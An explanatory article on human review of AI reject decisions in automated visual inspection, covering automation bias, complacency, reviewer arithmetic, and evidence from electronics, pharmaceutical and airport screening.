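# Human oversight of automated quality inspection: confirming or supervising AI reject decisions, and the evidence on automation bias

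## How an automated inspection system rejects a part, and where people stand

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and image-analysis software to find defective parts on a production line. A defect usually costs more the later it is found, because each step adds work to a part that will fail anyway. The 2024 paper *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* cites an American Society for Quality estimate that poor quality generates 10% to 15% of manufacturers' operating expenses. People still do much of the inspecting by eye, which is tedious and tiring. Models trained on example images can take over part of this work, but they reject some good parts and let some bad ones through.

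Many factories therefore have a person oversee the model. That person may confirm each reject before it takes effect, or may supervise a line that rejects parts automatically. Both arrangements are called human oversight, but the person can correct different mistakes in each and has to pay attention in different ways.

### From image to reject bin

At the Philips Consumer Lifestyle plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, pad-printing machines put the company logo on products. *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) describes two printing defects. In a double print, the whole logo appears twice, with some overlap. In an interrupted print, small areas lack pigment and look like scratches. Experts estimated that full automation would speed up the process by more than 40%. The example below follows one product through a hypothetical camera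 station where a trained model does the checking.

When a part arrives under the camera, a sensor triggers the shot. The model turns the image into a defect score, for example a number between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images that more closely resemble the defective examples from training. (A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a defect only if the model has been calibrated, meaning someone has checked that about nine in ten parts with that score are defective.) Software then compares the score with a threshold that an engineer chose beforehand. The part moves on if its score is below the threshold; otherwise the station issues an AI reject decision, which classifies the part as defective and marks it for removal from the line, and a pusher or an air jet moves it aside. The part then goes to scrap, to rework, where someone strips and reprints the logo, or to review, where a person looks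 at the part or its image and decides what happens to it.

The system can make two kinds of error. A false reject is a good part that it rejects, and an escape is a defective part that it accepts and passes down the line. The threshold determines how many of each occur. Suppose, for illustration, that a shift produces 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective.

| Threshold | Defective parts rejected | Escapes | False rejects | All rejects |
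|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 500 | 598 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 190 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 80 |

If *s* is the score and *t* is the threshold, the false-reject rate is P(*s* ≥ *t* | good part) and the escape rate is P(*s* < *t* | defective part). Raising *t* lowers the false-reject rate but raises the escape rate. Lowering both rates requires a better model or better images.

The best threshold depends on what the errors cost. If a false reject costs €2 and an escape €50, the errors in the three rows cost €1,100, €700 and €1,520, so the middle threshold is cheapest. If an escape costs €500, because the part ends up in a recall, the totals are €2,000, €5,200 and €15,020, and the factory should choose the lowest threshold and accept 500 false rejects. The positive predictive value, the share of rejects that are correct, is then low, at about 16% for a threshold of 0.3 against 88%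 for 0.8. Having someone retrieve the good parts from the reject bin can make a low threshold affordable, provided that this can be done cheaply and the person actually tells the good parts from the bad.

Some stations use two cut-offs instead of one. Klein (2026), in *Automated Visual Inspection*, describes systems that recommend pass, fail or review, so that inspectors see mainly the uncertain cases. Klein works for Zetamotion, which sells such systems, and that is a reason to rely on the description but not the performance figures. With cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.8, a person would review 518 parts from the invented shift and the system would decide the rest.

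Materials, suppliers and lighting change, as Klein points out, and the scores shift with them, so last month's threshold may give a different mix of errors today. Inspectors and suppliers may also disagree about what counts as a defect. Klein's example is the asphalt roofing shingle, whose surface is irregular by design. One odd patch may be ordinary texture, while a similar-looking one comes from lost granules and should fail. A factory needs agreement on whether a part is defective before it can call a reject "false".

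### Does the reject wait for a person?

In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a reject has no effect until a *reviewer*, who checks individual verdicts, confirms or overturns it. In a *human-on-the-loop* arrangement, the system acts by itself while a *supervisor* watches it as a whole and can step in to stop or adjust it.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" became common in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that deliver force only on a human command from weapons that engage targets under an operator who can override them. Fagan's *On the Loop* (2022) applied the terms to manufacturing, distinguished them by whether a human must approve an action in advance, and traced "in the loop" to engineering.

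The test needs some care at a real station because a reject has two stages. The pusher moves the part off the belt at once, and someone later scraps it, reworks it or puts it back. If the part stays in a holding bin until a reviewer has looked at it, the arrangement is in-the-loop, because a person still decides what happens to the part even after the pusher has removed it. If the bin goes to the crusher at the end of the shift whether or not anyone has looked, the station rejects parts by itself. It also does so if a screen automatically confirms a reject after ten seconds without an answer.

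The software's interface also doesn't show whether people confirm reject decisions or supervise them. *DVQI* (2023) presents an inspection system for circuit boards in which operators can validate the detected defects as necessary and follow the line on a live dashboard that marks good boards green and defective boards red. A factory could use such a system for either confirming or supervising, depending on whether each red board is held until somebody has validated it.

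One station can also combine the two. When a person reviews every reject, the accepted parts usually go unreviewed. In the invented shift, at a threshold of 0.5, the system passes 9,810 parts without human review, including all ten escapes. Confirming rejects can save good parts, but it cannot catch those escapes because the reviewer never sees them.

Trade and research usage is looser than this. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for an annotator who accepts or rejects artificial images of defects before a model trains on them. The annotator is only meant to catch obvious failures, and the decision doesn't affect any physical part. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) ties the phrase to active learning, a training method in which the model selects the images it would learn most from and a person labels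 them. Klein applies it to almost any arrangement in which specialists review, correct or improve automated decisions. These are all legitimate jobs for a person, but a supplier who advertises a human-in-the-loop system may mean only that someone labelled training images, so the buyer has to ask whether a reject waits for a person to confirm it.

### How people go wrong in front of a machine

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output in place of one's own search and checking. It produces two kinds of error, which Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define by what the machine did. In a *commission error*, the person accepts a wrong verdict from the machine. For example, the model mistakes a reflection on a sound logo for missing pigment, the reviewer confirms the reject, and a good product is scrapped. In an *omission error*, the person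 misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. This can happen even when reviewers see only rejects. The model might draw a box around a speck of dust, and the reviewer might correctly recognise the dust and release the product without noticing an unmarked gap in the logo two centimetres away.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. For example, a supervisor inspects twenty accepted products every hour, finds no defects for two weeks, and starts checking only once a day. The model has not improved in that time, and a smeared lens may have made its decisions less accurate.

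*Disuse* is the opposite error, in which a person overrules or ignores a correct machine verdict. At the lowest threshold in the table, about five rejects in six are false. A reviewer who has released good products all morning may then release a real double print out of habit. Where a person confirms rejects, disuse turns a defect that the model caught into an escape. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, discuss disuse alongside *misuse*, their word for over-reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* lists automation bias and complacency as two related causes of misuse.

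The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection of rare signals as time on a monitoring task grows. A supervisor watching a video feed of the line may spot an odd smear early in the session but miss the same smear two hours later. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* separates this effect of time from complacency, which comes from trust in a reliable machine. Even a supervisor who distrusts the model can become less attentive after a long stretch of watching. In practice the two overlap, since a system that rarely fails builds trust and also gives its supervisor little to look at. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* attributes a progressive vigilance decrement to long periods of such monitoring.

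Some of this literature concerns aviation, so factories should apply it with care. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in ten million hours of use, whereas the invented station makes 110 errors in a shift at a threshold of 0.5. Its reviewer sees false rejects all day, so over-trust may take a different form there or give way to disuse. Escapes, however, are rare and trigger no alarm, so a supervisor looking for them is in a situation closer to the pilot's.

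### One phenomenon or two

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Studies of complacency looked at people who monitor an automated system while manual tasks compete for their attention, and studies of automation bias looked at people who act on the output of a decision aid, such as an alert or a recommended diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of experiments and proposed one model to cover them. They argue that the two effects overlap, that attention is central to both, and that each arises from an interaction between the person, the situation and the properties of the automation. Someone who accepts a wrong verdict has often not paid attention to the evidence against it, just as a complacent monitor fails to look at the gauge.

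Their review also found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias likewise affected both groups, whether people worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If that holds on the factory floor, telling reviewers during induction to stay critical will achieve little.

Researchers still disagree about merging complacency and automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested wrong advice and missing advice as separate kinds of failure, and linked only wrong advice to automation bias. Under their classification, the overlooked gap in the logo counts as complacency, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey would count it as an omission error and so as automation bias. Romeo and Conti describe the field as still divided and use the two terms interchangeably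 for simplicity. The distinction is worth keeping for inspection because records of how reviewers answer wrong verdicts show automation bias, while records of how often anyone checks show complacency.

Romeo and Conti's review also reports less stark findings than those from 2010. Professional experience was the most important protection against automation bias, though experts remained susceptible, and people who knew that the system could err checked its advice more intensively. Three of the 35 studies reviewed found no automation bias as such. They found confirmation bias, with people following advice that agreed with what they already thought and resisting the rest. Researchers usually measure automation bias by how often people agree with incorrect advice, but a reviewer who confirms a false reject might have made the same mistake without the machine. To tell how much of the error the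 machine's verdict caused, researchers need to compare it with unaided judgement.

### When a person makes a difference

A reviewer provides real oversight of a reject decision if they would overturn it when the machine is wrong and uphold it when the machine is right. Romeo and Conti call this appropriate reliance. Both abilities are necessary because, of the 190 rejects at the middle threshold, 100 are false and 90 are correct. Confirming every reject would scrap 100 good products, as the machine would have done alone, while overturning every reject would save those products but release 90 defective ones.

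A high rate of agreement between reviewer and machine does not by itself show that either is performing well, because a poor model also produces high agreement if the reviewer clicks "confirm" without looking. Distinguishing this from an excellent model with an alert reviewer requires knowing the right answer for at least some of the parts, for instance from a *seeded test*, which plants cases with known answers in the normal work and counts how many the reviewer gets right.

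Requiring the system to wait for a person therefore does not guarantee meaningful oversight, and letting a person intervene guarantees even less. Human Rights Watch classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited, and quoted the robotic-warfare expert Peter W. Singer on a rocket-defence system whose operator had half a second to veto its decision. Fagan raises the same worry about factories, where an automated process may move too fast for anyone to challenge it. A reviewer who has one second per image, or no authority to put a product back on the belt, is only nominally in the loop.

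### How much of the evidence comes from factories

Very little of the evidence on automation bias comes from manufacturing. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies, published between 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies were in healthcare, and others dealt with defence, finance, public administration or the selection of job candidates. None came from manufacturing. The search explains part of the gap, since it left out conference papers and preprints and required terms such as "automation bias" or "over-reliance", which engineers who write about inspection may not use. For example, the list does not include the experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. But *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, which took an engineering approach, also found little research on how people and models could share visual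 inspection in a factory. The engineering papers on *DVQI* and on the Philips logos concentrate on the systems and describe the person mainly as a fallback or as the user of a screen.

Most of what is known about reviewers comes from studies of radiologists reading computer-marked scans, airport screeners clearing bags after an alarm, and technicians looking for flaws in materials. These people also search images for uncommon targets with a machine's output to consult, so reviewers at a camera station probably make the same kinds of error. It is much less certain that the effects are the same size, because a radiologist has years of training and takes minutes over a case, while a reviewer on a fast line may have only a few seconds while the reject bin fills up.

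## Deciding which parts a person reviews

Reviewers can correct the machine's mistakes only on the parts they are sent, so the choice of which parts to send determines which errors human oversight can remove. A factory can send the rejects, the accepted parts, the parts with uncertain scores, or everything.

| Parts the person reviews | Machine errors the person can correct | Errors the person can add |
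|---|---|---|
| Rejects only | False rejects | Escapes, by releasing a part that the model rightly rejected |
| Accepts only | Escapes | False rejects, by pulling out a good part |
| Uncertain scores only | Both kinds, if the score lies between the two cut-offs | Both kinds, in the same range |
| Everything | Both kinds | Both kinds |

Someone who reviews only rejected parts can't find escapes, however careful they are, and can make commission errors, such as confirming that a harmless reflection is missing pigment. Someone who reviews only accepted parts can find escapes, but can't recover good products from the reject bin. Their typical failure is an omission error, in which they pass a defect because the model didn't flag it.

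### Confirming rejects

When a person reviews only the parts that the model rejects, the review can reduce false rejects but cannot raise detection. Suppose the model rejects a share *h* of the defective parts and a share *f* of the good ones, and the reviewer confirms a share *c* of the true rejects and releases a share *r* of the false ones. Together they catch *h* × *c* of the defective parts and falsely reject *f* × (1 − *r*) of the good ones. Because *c* is at most 1, the share of defects caught cannot exceed *h*, and it falls with every true reject that the reviewer releases by mistake.

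A hypothetical line makes 10,000 parts in an eight-hour shift, and 1% of them are defective. The model catches 95% of the defects (*h*) and falsely rejects 2% of the good parts (*f*). It rejects 293 parts, 95 correctly and 198 wrongly, so its positive predictive value is 32%. Five defective parts escape. One reviewer has an average of about 98 seconds for each reject, which is plenty of time to pick up the part and turn it under a lamp, although rejects tend to arrive in bursts when something goes wrong upstream.

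If this reviewer confirms 90% of the true rejects and releases 80% of the false ones, false rejects fall from 198 to about 40. Escapes rise from 5 to 14.5, because the reviewer sends 9.5 of the 95 correctly rejected parts back to the line. The factory has saved about 158 good parts and let through 9.5 more bad ones, so review pays only if an escape costs less than about 17 false rejects. In general, with *p* as the share of parts that are defective, the break-even cost ratio is

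(1 − *p*) × *f* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *h* × (1 − *c*)).

If a false reject costs €2 and an escape costs €50, a ratio of 25, the review loses money even before wages, because it saves about €317 but adds €475 in escapes. To break even, the reviewer would have to confirm more than 93% of the true rejects, or more than 99% if an escape costs €500. A factory therefore needs to know *c* far more exactly than *r* when escapes are expensive. Neither is fixed for a given reviewer, and *c* may fall when most of the rejects the reviewer sees are false.

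A reviewer can still improve detection indirectly, by making a lower threshold practical. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the defects caught from 90 to 98 and the false rejects from 100 to 500. With a reviewer at *c* = 95% and *r* = 80%, the system at 0.3 catches 93 defects and rejects 100 good parts, which is three more defects than at 0.5 with the same number of false rejects. This gain disappears if *c* drops below about 92%, because the reviewer then releases at least as many defects as the lower threshold added.

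### Searching the accepted parts

To find escapes, a person has to review parts that the model accepted. Let *d* be the share of escapes that this person finds and *g* the share of good accepted parts that they wrongly reject. If they review only accepted parts, the system catches *h* + (1 − *h*) × *d* of the defects and falsely rejects *f* + (1 − *f*) × *g* of the good parts. If they review every part and make the final decision, it catches *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *d* of the defects and falsely rejects *f* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*) × *g* of the good parts.

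For the invented line, assume that the reviewer finds three of the five escapes and wrongly pulls out one good accepted part in 200.

| Arrangement | Parts to review | Seconds per part | Escapes | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | – | 5 | 198 |
| Rejects only | 293 | 98 | 14.5 | 40 |
| Accepts only | 9,707 | 3.0 | 2 | 247 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 2.9 | 11.5 | 88 |

Reviewing everything leaves more escapes than reviewing nothing, because the person finds three defects that the model missed but releases 9.5 that it had caught. The factory can avoid this by removing any part that either the person or the model rejects. That gives the same two escapes and 247 false rejects as reviewing only the accepted parts. The figures in the last row also rest on the generous assumption that the reviewer judges rejects as well in 2.9 seconds as in 98.

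Three seconds is short compared with the time inspectors take on injectable medicines. According to figures that Gassenbauer (2025) cites in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection*, an inspector handles 3.67 containers a minute on average, or one every 16 seconds. A machine that inspects 300 a minute does the work of 82 such inspectors. At 16 seconds per item, reviewing everything on the invented line would take nearly six people working the whole shift without breaks, while reviewing only the rejects would take one person about 80 minutes. This difference is probably the main reason factories review rejects, even though this cannot find any escapes.

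More time wouldn't make the person detect defects reliably either. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the error rate of most inspection tasks at 20% to 30% and reports that inspectors miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms. Inspectors miss more defects when they have too little time and raise more false alarms when they have too much. Reviewing the accepted parts would also turn up few defects, since only about one in 1,900 on the invented line is defective, so a factory may prefer to audit a sample of them.

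### Why a second check adds less than it seems to

Multiplying the model's miss rate by the person's gives the share of defects that both miss only if the person is as likely to spot a defect that the model missed as any other defect. In that case, if the model misses 5% of the defects and the person misses 20%, both miss 1%. The general formula for the share that gets past both is (1 − *h*) × *m*, where *m* is the share of the *model's* escapes that the person also misses. If *m* is 60%, three of the five escapes on the invented line remain, and the second check has found two defects instead of the four expected at 20%.

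*m* is likely to be high because the features that make a defect hard for a camera to detect (small size, low contrast, an awkward position) often make it hard for a person to see too. Gassenbauer gives the example of a particle 50 micrometres across in a clear solution in a 10 ml vial. A person with normal sight can make out a gap of that size on an eye chart at about 18 cm, but the standard manual inspection finds the particle only about 4% of the time. If a camera missed such a particle, an inspector checking the vial afterwards would rarely find it.

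False rejects have the same problem. If a reflection looks like missing pigment in the photograph, a reviewer who sees only that photograph may well agree with the model. Someone who tilts the part under a lamp has information the model lacked. This is a reason to give reviewers the part itself, or at least a picture from another angle, when the line allows it.

A further loss occurs even if the person and the model fail on different parts. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes the *fault rate effect*, the fall in defect detection over successive stages of re-inspection. Each stage removes defects, so the next inspector sees fewer. The paper models the inspector as a conservative signal detector, who needs strong evidence before calling a part defective. The effect matters most for a person who checks accepted parts, where the model has already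 removed nearly all the defects. People who review rejects see proportionally more defects because the model has concentrated them there.

### Machine search and human decision

Researchers were studying how to combine people and machines in inspection long before current image models. Much of the work goes back to Colin Drury, a human-factors researcher at the University at Buffalo, who treated inspection as a *search* for anything unusual followed by a *decision* on whether it is bad enough to reject. See and colleagues report that a model built from these two steps predicted inspectors' hits and false alarms well, with correlations above 0.8 in all but one case across 11 data sets. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* found that the best settings for the two steps could be chosen independently, which makes it easier to give one step to a computer and the other to a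 person.

The usual proposal was to let the machine search and the person decide. People are least reliable at searching, while deciding was long their strong point. Drury and Sinclair's *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (1983) compared inspectors with a prototype machine on 162 metal cylinders, which the inspectors examined first. For each of four types of fault, Drury and Sinclair plotted the share of defects the machine caught against the share of good parts it rejected, across its possible thresholds, and compared each inspector with the resulting curve. The inspectors did significantly better, largely because they made more sophisticated decisions. But Drury later concluded from the study that neither unaided inspectors nor total automation had been effective.

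Combining people and machines gave better results in later experiments. In *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection*, Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani (1998) found that a hybrid method took substantially less time than manual inspection and caused fewer errors in a generic manufacturing task, though they warned that cost needed separate consideration. See and colleagues cite 1993 work by Hou, Lin and Drury in which people, sensors and computers together usually outperformed any one of them alone.

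These results are consistent with the rule that reviewing rejects can't raise detection, because overall performance also includes false rejects, and a person who decides well can remove many of those. A hybrid may also beat an unaided person simply because the machine searches better. Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2003) made the most informative comparison in *Evaluation of best system performance*, testing three systems: a person alone, a computer that searched while the person decided, and a system in which person and computer shared both steps. The shared system performed best. This would be expected if people can find some of what a computer misses, since a person who only decides is limited to what the search found.

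Jiang and colleagues also varied the system's response bias and got the most accurate results with a system they called "risky". In signal detection theory, a risky observer reports a signal on weak evidence. If the term has that meaning here, the result supports setting the machine's threshold low when a person will check its findings.

The evidence from working equipment is less encouraging. The National Research Council's *Human Factors* (1999), a chapter on explosives detection at US airports, describes the same division of labour with baggage scanners: the machine searched the bag and the operator resolved its alarms. Operator and equipment together sometimes performed well below the equipment alone. This is the loss that *h* × *c* describes, although the chapter also attributes it to throughput pressure, poor training and very high staff turnover.

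The National Research Council noted that a security screener who has confidently cleared the highlighted area must still search the rest of the image, because a harmless object could be there to divert attention from a smaller threat. Product inspectors face the same problem even without deliberate decoys, because a real defect can lie outside the marked area. Reviewing a reject therefore includes some of the searching that people do badly, unless the reviewer is asked only whether the marked area is defective.

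The chapter's remedy was to certify the operator and the equipment together. Operators who resolve alarms would have to show that they can identify threats and clear harmless items with defined probabilities. A factory would do the equivalent by measuring *c* and *r*.

It is uncertain how far the old division still holds, because the 1983 machine was a prototype and a current model may decide better than its reviewer, at least on familiar defects. Even the researchers who favoured hybrids had no settled way to divide the work. *Theoretical issues in the design of visual inspection systems* (2004) called it problematic to distribute functions between person and machine in real time, and listed people's perception of the machine's performance as another unresolved issue.

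### Sending only the doubtful cases

With cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.8, the model from the threshold example rejects 80 parts by itself, 70 of them defective. It sends 28 defective and 490 good parts to a person. If the reviewer rejects 90% of those defective parts and releases 80% of the good ones, the system catches about 95 defective parts and rejects 108 good ones.

If the same person reviewed every part scoring above 0.3, about 88 defects would be caught, with 100 false rejects. Rejecting the 80 highest-scoring parts without review therefore prevents seven escapes but rejects eight more good parts. Most of those 80 rejects were correct, so the reviewer had more chances to overturn a correct reject than to fix a wrong one. The comparison assumes the reviewer is equally skilled on both groups, but doubtful parts are likely to be harder to judge.

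The weakness of this arrangement is that it misses defects when the model is confidently wrong. In this example, two defects score below 0.3 and leave the factory without anyone seeing them. A new kind of defect that resembles nothing in the training images may regularly score that low. Even a careful reviewer can't catch these defects, because the model's score determines which parts they see.

A system can send a part to a person when two models disagree, instead of when a score is uncertain. Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) tried this at the University of Strathclyde in *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*. They used a robot-mounted ultrasonic probe to scan two carbon-fibre samples of the type used in aircraft, containing 36 planted defects. One model analysed cross-sections of the material, another analysed the view from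 above, and a slower third model processed the full three-dimensional scan.

Tunukovic and colleagues describe three ways of using the models. The operator can review all the data with the models' suggestions on screen. Or the system can accept any finding that the two faster models agree on, and the operator judges only their disagreements. In the most automated version, the third model settles the disagreements and the operator supervises. The counts below combine both samples.

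| System | Person's task | False calls | Missed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section model | Review all data | 7 | 3 |
| Top-view model | Review all data | 4 | 0 |
| Three-dimensional model | Review all data | 9 | 0 |
| Two faster models compared | Judge 14 disagreements | 11, all sent to the person | 0, if the person judges correctly |
| All three models | Supervise | 0 | 0 |

The two faster models agreed on 33 of the 36 defects, and none of their false calls coincided. This left 14 areas for the operator to check, of which three were real defects and 11 were false calls. That is much less work than checking all 40 areas that the top-view model flagged. But only about one in five of the remaining areas would be a real defect, and if the operator dismissed any of the three, a defect that the top-view model had found would escape.

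The study reports model outputs and did not measure whether operators would judge these cases correctly. Its figure of zero missed defects for the two-model system counts a defect as found once it reaches the operator. The study therefore supports the claim that comparing models can shorten the review list, but it gives no value for *c* or *r*. Tunukovic and colleagues rate the risk, based on their judgement rather than an experiment, as low when the operator reviews everything, medium when the operator handles disagreements and high when the operator supervises.

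The three-model system's reported improvement of up to 17.2% in the F1 score, a measure that combines missed defects and false calls, matches the gap between its perfect score and the worst single-model result. The gain over the top-view model was smaller, at 4 points on one sample and about 8 on the other. All the defects were inserts of known size and shape, and the researchers still want to test natural flaws such as porosity.

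The samples also show how supposedly separate checks could fail together. The cross-section model missed two defects close to the far wall of the material, where their echoes almost merged with the wall's echo. The top-view model found them, but they were faint there too. Both models depend on the same automatic step to remove the wall's echo, and if that step had removed a defect entirely, both would have classified the area as clean. The three-dimensional model's input still includes the wall, but the model runs only where the other two disagree, so neither it nor the operator would have examined that spot.

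A third defect was fainter in the scan than it should have been because adjacent passes of the probe did not overlap enough. Poor scan data weakens every check that relies on it, including the operator's.

### Circuit boards and vials

Electronics factories review rejects on a large scale. Automated optical inspection photographs each assembled circuit board and flags suspected faults, which an operator then checks. Wadhwa and Trinnes, engineers at Rockwell Automation, write that inspection moved away from being purely manual because components had shrunk until they were barely visible, and inspectors grew tired and missed defects as a result.

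An article in the trade publication I-Connect007 describes the usual verification station as a PC in the production line with software that displays the fault images. The operator's main task there is often to dismiss "pseudo faults", the industry's term for false rejects. Siemens' *When automated processes actually slow down production* puts false calls at up to 95% of all alarms and warns that alarm fatigue leads inspectors to make mistakes. That figure is an upper limit from a company that sells a remedy, so it shouldn't be taken as an industry average. At that limit, the positive predictive value is 5%, and an operator dismisses 19 good boards or components for each real fault.

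Vendors offer to reduce false calls by placing another model between the inspection machine and the operator. Evertiq, another trade outlet, describes software that reviews every flagged defect, removes those it classifies as false calls with high confidence, and forwards the rest. Mycronic, which sells a similar product, says a 50% to 90% reduction in false calls is realistic. In its example, the software might cut ten flagged defects, eight of them false, to the two real ones.

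If a filter removed 90% of the false calls from a set of 95 false calls and five real faults, and removed nothing else, about one in three of the items left for the operator would be a real fault. That would be a much better job for a person. But the filter also reviews rejects, and it passes a share *s* of the true ones to the operator. The whole system catches *h* × *s* × *c*, so each real fault that the filter dismisses becomes an escape. A buyer should therefore ask how many real faults the software removed during trials, because the percentage reduction in false calls doesn't show this.

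Drug makers are more cautious about the second look. Gassenbauer describes the recommendations in the United States Pharmacopeia, a compendium of quality standards, for vials and other containers of injectable medicine. Normally, a person or a machine inspects every container once, and the quality unit then tests a sample of the accepted ones. People usually do this test because they notice rare or unexpected defects more readily than machines do.

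A factory may consider a two-stage inspection when a known cause, such as air bubbles or variation in the glass, produces many false rejects. Ejected or uncertain containers then go to a confirming inspection before anyone decides whether to accept or reject them. Requiring a known cause makes sense because a factory that knows bubbles are causing the rejects has reason to think many of them are false, and can tell the inspector what to look for.

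The amount of re-inspection can be large. Gassenbauer describes a thesis on freeze-dried medicines which suggested that neural networks might reduce the need for manual inspection from 30% to about 6%. This estimate is based on a small, unbalanced set of images and has not yet been confirmed on a production line.

Pharmaceutical practice also provides a rare benchmark for *c*. To measure how detectable a defect is, a panel of qualified inspectors examines the same containers many times. Containers that they reject at least 70% of the time fall into the "reject zone", where the industry expects an inspector to find the defect. A vial at the bottom of that zone still has a 30% chance of passing a single manual inspection, so an inspector who rechecks correctly ejected vials of this kind only once, in the ordinary way, may release nearly a third of them. The recheck therefore has to be more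 sensitive than the ordinary inspection, for instance by using an extended manual inspection.

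## Confirming alarms or letting the machine decide: evidence from airport screening

Airports also have to decide how to recheck what a machine has flagged. At many checkpoints, an explosives detection system analyses the X-ray image of each cabin bag and draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Under *on-screen alarm resolution*, the screener at the monitor clears the bag if the framed object looks harmless. Under *automated decision*, the bag goes to a *secondary search* whatever the screener thinks, and a second screener opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Most countries use automated decision, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications in Zurich. Others let screeners clear alarms on screen so that fewer bags need a search.

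Researchers have tested both procedures on professional screeners, using images in which the researchers knew where every threat was. The tests therefore show the benefits and drawbacks of having a person confirm alarms. Compared with automated decision, on-screen resolution also misses the threats that the machine flagged but the screener cleared, or *h* × (1 − *c*) in the notation of the previous section.

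The name "automated decision" is slightly misleading, because a person still opens the bag. The factory equivalent is a station that sends every reject to an electrical test or a hands-on inspection, not one that sends rejects straight to the crusher.

### Three procedures at two airports

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The experiments compared on-screen alarm resolution, automated decision and screening without automation. The screeners looked for bombs and bare explosives. Bare explosives are harder to find because they lack the power source, trigger, detonator and wires that screeners learn to recognise in a bomb, and they often look like a harmless lump of organic material.

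Automated decision gave the best joint detection of the three. It also produced slightly more false alarms, but Hättenschwiler and colleagues considered the level acceptable for an airport. They recommended that airports consider automated decision instead of on-screen resolution.

Part of this result was inevitable, because a screener who can't dismiss an alarm can't dismiss a true one. The experiments show that the loss was large enough to matter among trained professionals. Screeners with less than a year in the job gained most from the machine, improving substantially at detecting both bombs and bare explosives. Experienced screeners already detected bombs well without it and improved only on bare explosives. The participants also differed in how familiar they were with such aids, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

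### The cry-wolf effect

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) examines why screeners dismiss true alarms. In the study, 122 airport screeners did a simulated task with on-screen resolution, each using one of three simulated detection systems. The first resembled the machines then in use at airports, the second had a stricter threshold and so raised fewer false alarms, and the third represented a machine that an airport switches on for only a quarter of its bags.

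| Simulated system | Threats flagged | Harmless bags flagged | *d*′ | Positive predictive value | Alarms the screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

The column *d*′ gives each system's sensitivity, calculated here as *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means the system is better at separating threats from harmless objects, whatever its threshold.

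Screeners followed the second system's alarms far more often than the first's, although the two systems are equally sensitive. They followed the alarms of the first and third systems about equally often. Those two differ greatly in sensitivity but have the same positive predictive value, 0.3, so the screeners seem to have responded to how often an alarm was right.

The last column counts true and false alarms together, so a perfect screener would follow exactly 30% of alarms when 30% of them are true. The screeners' problem was choosing which alarms to follow. With the typical machine, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, the difficult targets, so the screener and the machine together detected fewer of these than the machine alone would have.

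This is the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people start to ignore alarms, including true ones, after many false alarms. In inspection terms, it is a form of disuse. CASRA points out that the screeners followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also cleared most of the typical machine's false alarms, which brought the final false-alarm rate close to that of the other two systems. This was a benefit because an airport that searched 20% of its bags would have long queues.

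An earlier conference paper, *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2019), suggested that screeners use *probability matching*, especially on difficult targets. A screener who has learned that 30% of alarms are real will answer "threat" to about 30% of them. This does no harm if they can tell which alarms are real, but if the image gives them no clue, they will confirm only about 30% of the real ones.

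When a screener can't judge an image, sending the bag to be searched is the better policy if a missed threat is more than (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* times as bad as a false alarm, where *v* is the positive predictive value. At 0.3, the threshold is 2.3 times, and anyone would consider a missed bomb worse than that. Hügli and colleagues advise airports to give clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever the positive predictive value is below 0.5. CASRA more specifically advises that screeners send every alarmed bag to secondary search. Under that instruction, screeners no longer confirm alarms, so the procedure is in effect automated decision.

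### The same loss on a production line

The invented 10,000-part line had a positive predictive value of 32%, close to that of the typical machine in the experiment. As an illustration, if its reviewer behaved like the screeners did with bare explosives and confirmed only half of the true rejects (*c* = 50%), 47.5 of the 95 defective parts that the model caught would go back to the line. Escapes would rise from 5 to about 52, more than half of the defective parts made in the shift.

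If the reviewer still released 80% of the false rejects, they would save 158 good parts, but only about 3.3 for each extra escape, compared with 17 in the original example. A report that counted only recovered parts would still make the station look like a success.

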